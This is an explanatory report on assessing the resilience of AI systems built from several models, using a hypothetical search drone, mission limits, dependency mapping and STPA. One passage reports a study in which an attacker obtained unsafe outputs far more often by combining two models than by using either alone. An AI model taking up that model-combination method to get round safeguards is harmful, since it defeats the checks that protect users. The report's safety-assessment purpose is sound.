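# Assessing the resilience of AI systems built from several models

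## Why testing each model alone is not enough

A multi-model system consists of two or more trained models that affect a shared result, together with the software and people that connect them. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars depend on many such models working together. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) points to 18 in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Chat services that look up documents before answering are also multi-model systems, as are teams of AI agents that divide a job.

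Engineers usually begin with component tests, which examine each model on its own with inputs that the tester supplies. These tests are cheap, repeatable and necessary. But even if every model does well on them, the system may not do its job when one model makes an error, a sensor fails or a message goes missing. A resilience assessment tries to determine whether it will, using evidence from the system as a whole.

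### Kinds of multi-model system

In a sequential pipeline, each model after the first works on the previous model's output. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a retriever model selects documents relevant to a user's question, and a language model (a model that produces text) writes an answer from them. An interface is the point where one model's output becomes another part's input. The interfaces in a pipeline form a line, so an assessor can at least tell which way an error will travel.

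Teams of agents lack that fixed direction. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often with tools such as a web browser. One agent may plan the work while another writes code and a third reviews it, and they may exchange messages for many rounds. An agent's mistake can come back to it in another agent's message and look like independent confirmation.

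Other systems use models to duplicate or check one another. Two detectors may vote, a spare model may take over when the main one stops, or a small classifier may screen what a large model writes. This helps only if the models fail on different occasions. If they learned from the same data or use the same camera, one event can make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Such failures are hard to avoid in vehicles because a safety check on the steering needs the positions of other cars, which usually come from another trained model.

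Real systems mix these arrangements. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) covers 23 systems with several models each, some of which show more than one pattern. Fifteen offered alternative models for the same task, for the user or the software to choose from. Seven ran models in sequence, seven used them for unrelated functions, and two combined the results of several models. Vlog, one of these two, turns videos into text descriptions with six models, the last of which is a language model that combines the outputs of the other five. Models used for unrelated functions share no result, so they fall outside the definition above. Agent teams, which have spread since 2024, are not among the patterns.

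Much of the recent literature uses the term "compound AI systems" for roughly what this report calls AI systems built from several models. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines them as systems that coordinate models and conventional software through explicit control logic, meaning the code that decides which component handles an input, what context it receives and how to combine the partial results. This definition is useful to an assessor because it includes the connecting code in the system, so a fault in that code is a fault of the system even if every model works correctly.

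### A search drone

A hypothetical search drone flies over rough country to find missing people and drop supplies to them. It carries three trained models. A person detector marks places in camera images where someone seems to be. A terrain classifier labels ground as safe or unsafe for a supply drop. A route planner uses both results to choose where the drone flies next and where it drops supplies.

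The drone's detector and classifier send their results to the planner in parallel, so the drone resembles the systems that join results. Unlike a captioning program, it also has a feedback loop, because the planner's route determines which ground the camera passes over next. A poor route therefore changes the later inputs of all three models, an effect that no set of stored test images can reproduce.

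### Reliability, robustness and resilience

A misprediction is a wrong output from a model that is otherwise running normally, such as when the detector marks a boulder as a person. A disruption is an event that makes the system's work harder, such as fog, a lost message between the classifier and the planner, a failed model, or a hostile input like a pattern painted on a roof to fool the detector. Disruptions often cause mispredictions, but the detector can also mistake a boulder for a person on a clear day.

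Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions. A drone that completes nearly all its searches in the weather its makers planned for is reliable, but that record is little evidence of how it will perform in other conditions, such as fog. Robustness is how little performance falls under a disruption. A detector is robust to fog if it still finds almost everyone it would have found in clear air. Resilience is the ability to keep meeting the mission objective through a disruption, or to return to meeting it in time. The mission objective is a measurable statement of what the whole system must achieve, with limits and a time window.

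Robustness and resilience can each exist without the other. Suppose fog badly degrades the detector's performance, but the drone responds by flying lower and slower and searching the same ground again. If the supplies still arrive within the time window, the drone was resilient despite the large drop in performance. (Slow, low flight of this sort is a degraded mode if the designers planned it.) Now suppose the fog makes the detector miss only a few people, but the planner marks each overflown strip as finished and never returns to it. The missed people get no supplies, even though the detector looks robust on any chart of its accuracy.

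These definitions are close to existing usage. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives resilience three parts: preparation, the ability to withstand stress and maintain essential functions even in a degraded state, and recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) distinguishes resilience from the older engineering ideas of reliability and fault tolerance. Reliability work tries to make failure less probable, and fault tolerance deals with failure modes that the designers listed in advance, while resilience also has to cover conditions that nobody listed. This last part is the hardest to show because an assessor can only test a finite list of disruptions.

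*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes learning in its definition of resilience, so a system must handle each disruption better than the last. The definition used for the drone does not require this; a drone that copes equally well with every fog bank is resilient enough. The compendium also reports a score that Al Shikh and colleagues proposed in 2025, the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from early errors or ambiguities. The formula divides recoveries by all multi-step tasks, including those in which nothing went wrong, so an agent that rarely errs will score badly. The score also sets no time limit, but a recovery after nightfall may be useless to a search mission, which is why the drone definition includes a time window.

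### Why component results do not carry over

A test of the route planner alone would use correct positions of people and correct terrain labels, or errors the tester chose. In flight, the planner receives the outputs of the detector and the classifier, whose errors follow patterns, such as mistakes on boulders of a certain shape or on wet rock in low sun. The test score therefore measures how the planner performs on different inputs from those it receives in flight.

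Conventional software suffers less from this problem because it has specifications. Kästner and colleagues compare a tax program with an image-captioning system. Each part of the tax program is right or wrong for a given input, and if every part is right, the tax return should in principle be right too. If the return is wrong, a programmer can check each step to find the error. Nobody can write such a specification for "a good caption", and developers accept from the start that a model will sometimes be wrong. They instead measure its average accuracy on sample data, which Kästner and colleagues say "does not compose nicely".

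In 2017, Nushi and colleagues analyzed an image captioning system made of three models. The first detects objects in a picture, the second writes 500 candidate sentences from the detected words, and the third ranks the sentences against the picture. For one image, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The image contained no blender, and no single model was wholly responsible for the error. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had used the word in an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence from a list in which the other candidates were hardly better.

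With a second image, correcting one model's output made the final caption worse. The system had described a teddy bear on top of a computer, but the picture contained no computer. The researchers edited the detector's output by hand, removing "computer" and raising every object that was present to full confidence. The new caption included a person, whom the detector had never reported. Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the greater weight on "glasses" led to a sentence about someone wearing them, and that the language model supplied a person as the likelier wearer. A test of the detector alone would have recorded the correction as an improvement. One picture cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that improving a component does not always improve the system. Kästner and colleagues add that a model may learn to compensate for the usual mistakes in its inputs, in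 which case fixing an earlier component removes the errors it had adjusted to.

Errors also differ in how long their effects last. *CREATE* (2026) describes experiments on embodied AI systems, which act through a body in a physical or simulated world. The experiments injected bit errors, meaning wrong ones and zeros in the computation, into a language model that served as planner and into a controller that picked the individual actions. The system runs the planner once for many steps, so a single misleading instruction led to a long run of useless actions. It runs the controller at every step, so a later decision can correct an earlier one, and several actions may be acceptable anyway. Even so, the success rate fell markedly when around one bit in ten thousand was wrong in the controller. A model's error rate counts its wrong outputs but not the later steps that each one spoils. Engineers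 call the spread of an error from one part of a system to others propagation. In the drone, a strip wrongly marked as searched propagates much further than one blurred frame.

Testing each model alone also doesn't show how often their errors coincide. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) works through a case with two studies, one relating AI systems' benchmark scores to the defects in their drafts, the other measuring how many defects a review removes. Combining the two to predict the quality of the final text works only if reviewers catch a given defect equally often whatever the score of the system that wrote the draft. High-scoring systems might write more fluent errors, which reviewers are more likely to accept. The combined prediction would then be wrong even though both studies were correct. Similarly, fog can make the drone's detector and classifier fail in the same minute,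 so multiplying their error rates as though they were independent would understate how often both are wrong together.

Some failures do not lie in any single component. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval pipeline that gave poor answers for eleven days before anyone noticed. Someone had rebuilt the index, which stores a list of numbers representing each document's meaning, and the rebuild changed how those numbers were scaled. As a result, 40 per cent of the documents that the retriever ranked highest were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing content. Every health check still passed, because the checks covered only response time, error messages and uptime. Both models would probably also have passed if tested separately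 during those eleven days with a tester's own documents and index.

A silent failure is one that raises no alarm because every part appears to be working. About half of the 150 incident reports that Paul and Nandy collected described silent failures, which teams took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The collection over-represents users of two popular software frameworks, so the share is rough. It may well be too low, since silent failures that nobody notices are not reported.

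Regulation can miss silent failures in the same way. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the corresponding British rules already apply to AI systems that support financial services. Under such rules, firms conventionally set a tolerance for how long an outage may last. A service that answers every request promptly but wrongly has no outage, so it does not breach the tolerance.

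### The 2023 paper and the 150-fold claim

The explicit proposal to assess the resilience of a whole AI system against its mission comes from work for the US Army. Linkov, Stoddard and colleagues presented it in *Toward Mission-Critical AI* (2023) at the International Conference on Cyber Conflict, which NATO's cyber defence centre held in Tallinn. Igor Linkov is a senior technical manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers. One of his eight co-authors, Petar Tsankov, is chief executive of LatticeFlow, a Zurich company that sells tools for diagnosing AI models. *Cybertrust* (2022), an earlier paper from the same circle, had called for AI that is "actionable and interpretable", and the 2023 title added "resilient". The earlier paper based trust more on formal tools from decision analysis than on explanations of a model's inner workings.

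LatticeFlow (2023) announced the collaboration in August of that year, which came out of a three-year engagement with the Army. According to the company, assessing the whole system requires testing each model, modeling how the models interact, and specifying the mission-critical objectives. The announcement gives the example of a vehicle in which several models process raw sensor data and pass structured results to a controller that steers. Linkov says in the announcement that the aim is to meet the objectives "despite potential disruptions and mis-predictions during deployment".

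The announcement also reports that the performance of one model, an aircraft detector, did not depend on which way the aircraft pointed, but became unstable when the lighting changed and fell to 75 per cent over cities. A second result, which has attracted more attention, is that during environmental disruptions the individual models could show only minor degradation while the entire system degraded "by 150x".

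LatticeFlow names neither the metric behind this figure nor the number of runs, which makes the figure nearly impossible to interpret. A 150-fold increase could mean that the crash rate rose from one flight in 100,000 to 150 in 100,000, or from one in 200 to three in four. The comparison may also use two different scales, a percentage drop for the model's accuracy and a multiple for the system's failure rate, and this could account for much of the contrast. LatticeFlow also had a product to sell. The claim is consistent with the mechanisms described above, through which small component errors can become large system failures, but a single demonstration does not show that the factor of 150 is typical or applies to other systems.

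At about the same time as the Army work, Van Bossuyt, Papakonstantinou and colleagues approached critical systems with AI components through risk management and cybersecurity in *Model Based Resilience Engineering for Design and Assessment of Mission Critical Systems*. Researchers have been slower to agree on a method. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of compound AI systems published two years after the Tallinn conference, still found no unified evaluation framework that covered system-level measures such as robustness and response time alongside task accuracy.

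An assessor therefore has to draw on several fields. The assessor starts with the mission objective and a map of how the models depend on one another, and uses them to estimate how errors might combine. The next step is to choose disruptions, run the whole system under them enough times to tell an effect from chance, and score the results. The assessor then looks for the weak point, tests a remedy, and decides how widely the evidence applies and when it will be out of date.

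## Stating what the system must still achieve

Assessing a system's resilience requires a mission objective that states which functions are essential and how many minutes recovery can take, because definitions of resilience, such as the one in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), do not settle this for a particular system. Without that objective, evaluators cannot say whether a drone that searched more slowly in fog passed or failed.

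### From a purpose to four limits

The purpose "find missing people and drop supplies to them" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how much ground the drone must search, how soon, or at what risk to the people below. An assessor makes it testable by naming the mission's essential functions, choosing an observable outcome for each, and setting a limit and a time window for each outcome.

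One way to find the essential functions is to identify what would count as mission failure. In *Methods in Support of Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering*, Beling (2024) traces a failure through a chain of events that may end in a "loss state", which the owners of the mission and the system define. The search mission fails if a person stays undiscovered, or if a package lands where an injured walker has to climb onto a cliff edge to reach it. Live video for headquarters is useful, but losing it causes neither outcome, so the objective need not include it.

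The drone's objective has four limits, whose numbers are illustrations:

| Function | Observable outcome | Limit | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the ground | Share of the planned area searched | At least 75% | The first 20 minutes of each mission |
| Keep going | Longest break in the search | At most 3 minutes | Each mission |
| Notice people | Passes in which a person comes into view and the drone misses them | At most 1 in 100 | Passes across many missions |
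| Choose drop sites | Missions in which the drone proposes an unsafe site | At most 1 in 1,000 | Many missions |

None of these is a model metric such as accuracy. Samantha Finkelstein makes the same distinction for language models in a workshop report from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2026), which the US Department of Defense funds. She puts accuracy and response time at the model level, and human safety and mission impact at the application level.

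A component test can underestimate or overestimate how well the system performs. The drone's detector examines many frames during one pass over a person. If it missed the person in half of them, it would do poorly in a component test, but the drone might still report nearly everyone because one good frame can be enough. If a detector succeeded in 98 per cent of frames but the other 2 per cent came from whole passes over people lying under trees, the drone would miss about 2 passes in 100, which could break the limit.

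The evidence for an outcome should also come from outside the models under test. The route planner keeps its own record of finished strips, but if it wrongly marks a strip as finished, that record will overstate the area searched. The flight path and the camera's field of view are better evidence of what the drone searched.

No limit is enough on its own. A drone that alternated three-minute stops with one-minute bursts of searching would meet the second limit but fail the first, because it would search for only a quarter of the time. Even together, the limits leave gaps, since the 75 per cent limit allows the drone to skip the hardest quarter of the area, perhaps the woodland, on every flight. Skipping it would also make the third limit easier to meet. A rescue service that cannot accept this should set a minimum for each kind of ground.

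The limits also set no minimum for supplies delivered, so a drone that never proposed a drop would satisfy the fourth limit. Leaving out a minimum is reasonable only if a ground crew can carry supplies to anyone the drone finds. Otherwise, the service would need a fifth limit to set one.

### Operating conditions and degraded modes

A limit is of little use unless the objective states where and when it applies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its main claim about a system on the system's performance "within its defined scope". If the scope leaves out fog, failures in fog are not counted. The drone's scope should therefore list the ordinary conditions (daylight, a range of wind speeds, types of terrain, a trained operator on duty) and the disruptions during which the limits must still hold.

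Ordinary conditions are often worse than designers assume. Hulse and Irshad, of NASA's Ames Research Center, note that many serious events combine a failure with operations that had already deteriorated, for example through poor maintenance or a staff shortage. Failure models often start from an ideal state. The drone's normal conditions should include a worn battery and a scratched lens.

A simulation by Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber shows how far results depend on conditions. It appears in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). In the simulation, an unmanned vehicle crosses a minefield while an AI model, a human expert or both judge which roads are clear. Singh and Szajnfarber compared 21 ways of dividing the work, with 5,000 runs in each environment. One arrangement gave each type of terrain to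 whichever judge was better at it, but lost that advantage on maps with only one type. When an arrangement relied on people, the vehicle hit more mines as the maps grew, because the researchers had built in an assumption that the experts would tire. A limit for "minefields" that mentioned neither size nor terrain would have hidden both effects.

A degraded mode is a planned way of operating with reduced performance, and the objective should list which degraded modes are acceptable. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends that designers specify fallback behaviour in advance, keep it within bounds, make it cautious by default, and have it return control to the operator once the connection or the system's confidence recovers. For each mode, the assessor needs to know what triggers it, which limits still apply, how long it may last and what ends it.

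In fog, the drone may fly lower and slower, but all four limits still apply. If the terrain classifier fails, the drone may keep searching without proposing drops. If the planner fails, conventional software may steer the drone along parallel strips. The drone may also land after some failures, but landing interrupts the search, so the mission counts as lost unless the drone resumes searching within three minutes and still covers enough ground.

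One routing rule in the minefield simulation has modes of this kind. After hitting a mine, the vehicle becomes cautious and takes the road most likely to be clear. If the crossing then takes twice as long as expected, the vehicle becomes bold and takes the apparently clear road that offers the most progress. The triggers are exact enough to test, but the second rests on a judgement that lateness justifies more risk. The mission owner should make that judgement rather than leave it to a programmer by default.

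Many degraded modes hand the problem to a person, who may be busy. Singh and Szajnfarber mention the robotaxi company Waymo, whose remote staff help cars out of situations the cars cannot resolve. Waymo needs fewer helpers than cars because few cars usually need help at once. That assumption failed when power cuts in San Francisco stalled many cars together. The description of a mode that relies on an operator should therefore state how many drones one operator can rescue at once.

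### Who sets the limits

The people who will be affected by a failure, or held responsible for it, should set the limits. Engineers can tell them what is achievable and what a test can measure. Beling splits the work among several teams. People who have operated similar systems identify the consequences, attack specialists estimate how likely each attack is, and test specialists judge what can be measured. Systems engineers run the process. This division makes it harder for developers to choose limits that their product already meets.

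A 2023 National Academies report on AI testing in the US Air Force similarly concludes that end users, as much as developers and testers, define how much testing is enough. It adds that users will compare an AI system with what they had before, so the rescue service can base its numbers on its existing search methods. Covering 75 per cent of the area is an improvement worth paying for if a search team on foot covers half of it in the time available, but it may not be if a crewed helicopter covers 90 per cent.

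Safety limits must stay separate from speed and cost, because an average lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. Suppose the drone's makers scored it by averaging the share of the area searched and the share of missions without an unsafe proposal. If missions with an unsafe proposal rose from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, the score would fall by 0.0045. Searching one more percentage point of the area would raise it by 0.005, so the score would improve even though ten times as many missions had an unsafe proposal.

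The minefield simulation has a trade of this sort in one of its routing rules, which picks the road with the lowest expected time:

expected time = driving time + (1 − C) × 60 minutes

Here C is the system's confidence that the road is clear, and 60 minutes is the time it takes to remove a mine. A straight road takes 20 minutes, so at 85 per cent confidence its expected time is 29 minutes. A diagonal road takes about 28 minutes, so at 95 per cent confidence its expected time is about 31 minutes. The rule selects the straight road, which saves about two minutes on average but is three times as likely to have a mine.

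That choice is sensible in the simulation, where hitting a mine delays the vehicle by an hour but never destroys it. It would be indefensible if soldiers were following the vehicle. The simulation grew out of a student competition, and SERC (2024) listed the time to clear a passage among the main measures of success and left lethality to later stages. Singh and Szajnfarber report crossing time and mines hit separately, so a reader can see the trade-off, but their ranking of the arrangements by robustness averages the two.

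Engineers can also enforce safety limits with a separate module. At the workshop that SERC reported on, Matthew Harris of the company SAIF Autonomy described drones controlled by a language model, with an independent module that watched for violations such as leaving the permitted area or exceeding the payload limit. The module intervened regardless of what the language model had commanded, and in live flights it predicted and prevented violations. A module like this can enforce only limits that someone has written down.

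### FOREST and FAIREST

Two related frameworks from US defence research turn objectives of this kind into test plans. One of them, FOREST (Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test), grew out of work on cyberattacks. *The "FOREST" Concept and Meta-Model for Lifecycle Evaluation of Resilience*, by Sherburne, Clifford and colleagues, distinguishes assurance, which is confidence that a system has no exploitable weaknesses, from resilience, which is its ability to recover after losing a function. FOREST assumes that something has already gone wrong and divides recovery into eight elements.

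In the sequence Beling describes, the system senses that it has lost a function, isolates the cause and selects a response. Further elements cover whether operators have confidence in the response and can test it, and what records the system keeps for later analysis. Each element leads to requirements that a tester can measure, such as the time taken to sense a loss or carry out a response. INCOSE (2025) lists an Army surveillance drone, a pipeline and wind farms among the applications of the wider engineering method that includes FOREST.

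The search drone must complete all these steps within its three-minute limit. If the drone takes two minutes to notice that its detector has frozen, one minute remains to find the cause, choose a response and resume the search. If the team times each step, it can see which one took too long when the drone exceeds the limit.

Researchers at Virginia Tech adapted FOREST to AI in SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, December 2025). An AI system can deteriorate without any part breaking, for example when incoming data no longer resemble the training data or when an attacker has corrupted the training data. The team classified such disturbances, which it calls catalysts, and defined nine elements across three phases of testing: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The elements form a network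 with no fixed order.

SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a short summary of the project, names eight aspects of resilience: noticing a drop in performance, tracing its cause, responding to it, evaluating the response, operator confidence, operator readiness, assurance that the response is carried out, and testing again afterwards. Three of the eight concern whether a response works and can be relied on again, and a test that ends once the drop is detected would leave them out.

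The team demonstrated FAIREST on a simulated minefield that several agents had to cross while visibility fell. According to SERC, agents using the strategy based on FAIREST encountered fewer mines than agents using the degraded model. SERC's summary doesn't give the number of mines or runs, or how far visibility fell, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The student competition shows how such a simulation can work. Emma Meno, who led FAIREST, also co-wrote an account of the competition in the INCOSE magazine. Aerial vehicles scanned for mines, an AI model and a human expert judged the results, and ground vehicles cleared a path. In the first phase the organisers gave teams a table of the AI's accuracy, which ranged from 56 to 96 per cent depending on the location. Teams could not retrain the detection models, so any improvement had to come from how they combined the parts.

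The FAIREST demonstration shows that a team can take the method from plan to test, and that in one environment a planned response did better than carrying on with a degraded model. That is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a simple rule, such as slowing down when visibility drops, would show more about what the framework adds. "Fewer mines" also doesn't amount to a pass, since the vehicles may have crossed much more slowly and the team leaves the choice of threshold values to future research. If the team had set limits on mines and time, the same runs could have shown whether the system was good enough.

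### How objectives go wrong

A proxy often replaces the outcome because it is easier to measure. In the student competition, the University of Virginia team tracked how often its ground vehicle moved into places where mine detection was less than 50 per cent accurate. Avoiding such places is a sensible aim, and tracking these moves helps warn an operator during a mission. But the vehicle could enter such places less often and still hit more mines, if its detours led through ground where detection was better but mines were denser. Proxies are safe as long as the team also counts the outcome and judges the system by that count.

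A missing time window is harder to spot, because a requirement reads well without one. *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou's NASA presentation on writing requirements, includes an example from a set of Lockheed Martin aerospace test problems. When a sensor exceeds its limits and certain other conditions hold, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup". This requirement gives the trigger and the response but no deadline, so a pull-up a minute after the trigger would satisfy it as written. "The drone shall resume searching after a lost message" also lacks a deadline.

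A "safe stop" can also be mistaken for success. If the drone lands at the first trace of fog, it stays within its safety limits, because it proposes no unsafe site and nobody comes into view for it to miss, but it fails its mission. If the test log has only one column for the result, someone will probably enter "safe stop, passed". The log needs separate columns for the safety limits and the mission.

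A drone that always flies low and slowly illustrates a milder form of the same mistake. It looks resilient because fog barely changes its performance, but it performs no better in clear air. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which concerns people who work with AI advice, guards against this by requiring results from both normal conditions and the stress test. Otherwise, a design could score well by discouraging people from using advice that is usually good. The drone's limits should likewise apply in both clear weather and fog.

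The same framework requires researchers to specify the disturbance before the test, and the limits also need to be set by then. Suppose the drone searches 71 per cent of the area in fog, and the team then decides that 70 per cent is enough. That limit may be reasonable, but the team cannot use the runs that prompted it as evidence that the drone meets it. The rescue service should date and sign the limits before the first run. If it later changes one, it should record the reason and order new runs.

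## Mapping how the models depend on one another

A dependency map is a drawing or table of what each part of a system needs from the others. The drone's four limits must hold for the whole mission, and the map lets an assessor trace which models, links and people could break each one. Assessors need the map before they choose disruptions, because a tester who does not know that two models share a camera will not think to check what happens when both lose it.

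### How to draw the map

Mapping starts with a list of all the system's parts, including those that aren't models. The drone also has a flight controller (conventional software that turns a route into motor commands), a stored record of finished strips, a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver, a radio link and a battery. An operator approves or refuses each drop. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise drawing the system's boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. This puts the rule that makes the drone fly lower in fog inside the boundary and the fog itself outside.

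Next, the assessor draws an arrow for each flow of information and labels it with what it carries. "Position of a possible person" is a useful label, but "data" or "status" is too vague. Some parts affect each other without sending messages, by changing their surroundings. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposes a notation with a special line for these links, and separate symbols for predictable software, probabilistic software and people. The drone's diagram needs this line from the planner to the detector, because the planner affects the detector only through the route.

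Each interface then gets a record with five entries: what the data means, its units, its timing, the confidence attached to it, and what the receiver does if it fails to arrive. Filling in these entries exposes faults that tests of the individual models would not find. Suppose the detector gives a person's position relative to the drone, and the planner adds this to the drone's current position. If the drone flies at 10 metres a second and the message takes three seconds to arrive, the planner places the person 30 metres from their true position, even though neither model made an error.

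The entry for meaning should also state whether an item is an observation or a conclusion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical maritime surveillance system that keeps its memory from one watch to the next. The system passes on its inferences along with the sightings without marking which are which, so the relieving officer cannot tell how far to trust the surveillance picture.

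To find feedback loops, the assessor follows the arrows from each part and notes where they lead back to it. The loop through the drone's route takes seconds to complete, but others take months. Darius and colleagues warn that AI agents that supply one another's training data may all deteriorate over time. If the drone's makers trained the next detector on images labelled by the current one, every person the current detector missed would be labelled as empty ground in the training data.

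Finally, the assessor marks what the parts have in common: training data, base models (large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks), sensors, suppliers and computing hardware. The flows alone will not reveal this, because no arrow connects two models that learned from the same images. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two base models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system cannot show. Buying from two suppliers gives little protection if both adapted the same base model, so the assessor has to ask each supplier which base model it used.

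### The drone's map

The drone's main interfaces might have the following records, which are illustrations:

| Interface | Meaning | Units and timing | Confidence | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to detector and classifier | Image of the ground | Pixels, with time of capture | None | Both models reuse the last image |
| Detector to planner | Places where someone seems to be | Metres on the map, with time of image | Score from 0 to 1 | Empty list, as if nobody were there |
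| Classifier to planner | Whether ground is firm and level enough for a drop | Map squares, no time | None | Planner keeps the old label |
| Planner to flight controller | Next stretch of route | Metres, metres per second | None | Drone hovers |
| Planner to operator | Proposed drop site | Map position | None | Blank screen, as if there were no proposal |
| Operator to planner | Approval or refusal | Yes or no for a numbered site | None | No drop |

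In four of the six rows, the receiver cannot distinguish missing data from normal data, so a silent failure could start at any of those four. The problem is easy to fix in the detector's row. If the detector sent "image examined, nobody found" after each empty image, the planner would detect when the messages stopped.

The map has three loops, all of which pass through the planner. One runs through the route, the camera and the two image models. Another runs through the operator, whose refusal of a drop site may lead the planner to propose a different one. The last runs through the record of finished strips, which the planner both writes and reads, so a wrong entry persists. The models also share parts. The detector and the classifier use the same camera, all three models run on one computer, and every position depends on the same satellite receiver. If the two image models were also both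 trained on pictures of one valley in summer, snow could mislead both.

### Four ways an assembly can fail

Richard and colleagues, who write about teams of AI agents in military command, describe four pathways by which a system can fail even though its parts passed their tests. They find eight assumptions behind established testing, and all four pathways undermine the same one: that a part's tested behaviour remains a good guide once the part is inside the system. They drew the pathways from published work, much of it recent and untested in military settings. All four are easy to recognise in the drone.

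Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that nobody can trace to one part. Suppose the planner sends the drone back to any place where the detector's confidence was low, and low sun on wet boulders keeps that confidence low from every angle. The drone circles the boulders until its battery runs down, although the planner followed its rule and the detector reported its confidence correctly. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

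Outputs that are valid individually can also conflict. The detector reports a person in a clearing, and the classifier labels the clearing as firm and level. Both outputs are correct, but a planner that combines them may drop the package on the person. In a military example from Richard and colleagues, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Human staffs used to check for such conflicts as they coordinated their plans, and that check disappears when software merges the plans.

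As an error propagates, it can seem more certain each time a part relays it. The detector marks a boulder as a person with a score of 0.55. The planner passes the position to the operator without the score, the operator sees a marker on a map, and the ground crew hears on the radio that the drone has found someone. Richard and colleagues conclude that whether an error grows or fades depends more on the topology, the pattern of who passes information to whom, than on the error itself. If the operator also received the image, the error would probably stop there.

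The fourth pathway is configuration, or how the parts are connected. The drone's planner could wait until it has both models' results for the same image, or it could use the latest result from each. If the classifier slows down, the first design may halt the search for more than three minutes, while the second may propose drops based on outdated labels. Both designs use the same models, so component tests cannot reveal the difference. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of agent teams in which the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

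### Working back from an unsafe action

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an assessor a systematic way to search the map. The assessor names the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also keeps a process model, which represents the process's current state and may be wrong.

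The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, all of which could occur with the drone's planner. The planner may omit a necessary command, such as an order to return to an unsearched strip. It may give a harmful one, such as an order for a drop at a cliff edge. It may order a drop too early, before the drone reaches the site. It may also end slow flight too soon, while the fog persists.

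The analyst works back through the loop from the unsafe command. If the planner proposes a drop at a cliff edge, its process model probably lists that ground as safe. The classifier may have mislabelled the ground, or a positioning error may have attached the label to the wrong map square. Perhaps no new label arrived and the planner kept the old one, as the interface record permits. The analyst also considers how a correct command could go wrong, for instance if a gust carries the package over the edge. Each cause suggests a design requirement or a test.

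Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. In the version described in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), the analyst divides the system into components, lists how each can fail, and traces the effects upwards. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the scores to rank it. A cause that existing controls would very probably catch scores 5 for detectability, which lowers the ranking of silent failures. An assessor who uses this ranking should reverse the detectability scale.

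FMEA is good at finding the effects of a frozen camera or a failed radio, but it can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of the local ferries triggered the devices in cars parked aboard. The devices worked as designed, but nobody could drive the cars ashore.

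According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing components one by one works only if they operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways an analyst can examine in pairs. The drone fails at least the first three conditions because its models share a camera, its planner receives imperfect inputs in flight, and a feedback loop runs through its route.

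The evidence that STPA finds more hazards is mixed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many others, but they teach and promote the method. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a collision-avoidance system for cars and obtained similar results, though one system is not enough to settle the question. The two methods can be used together. For a system whose main difficulty is how its parts interact, it makes sense to begin with STPA and use FMEA for the hardware.

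Analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, applies it to a safety tool consisting of a language model, automatic validators, a voting step, an export gate and an engineer on call. It identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call and two documents from different model versions without anyone noticing the mismatch. An interface record for a language-model system should therefore include the model version. STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely each cause is, so any probabilities on the map have to come from a separate calculation.

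### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem lay largely in the information passed between the software that classified objects and the software that predicted their paths.

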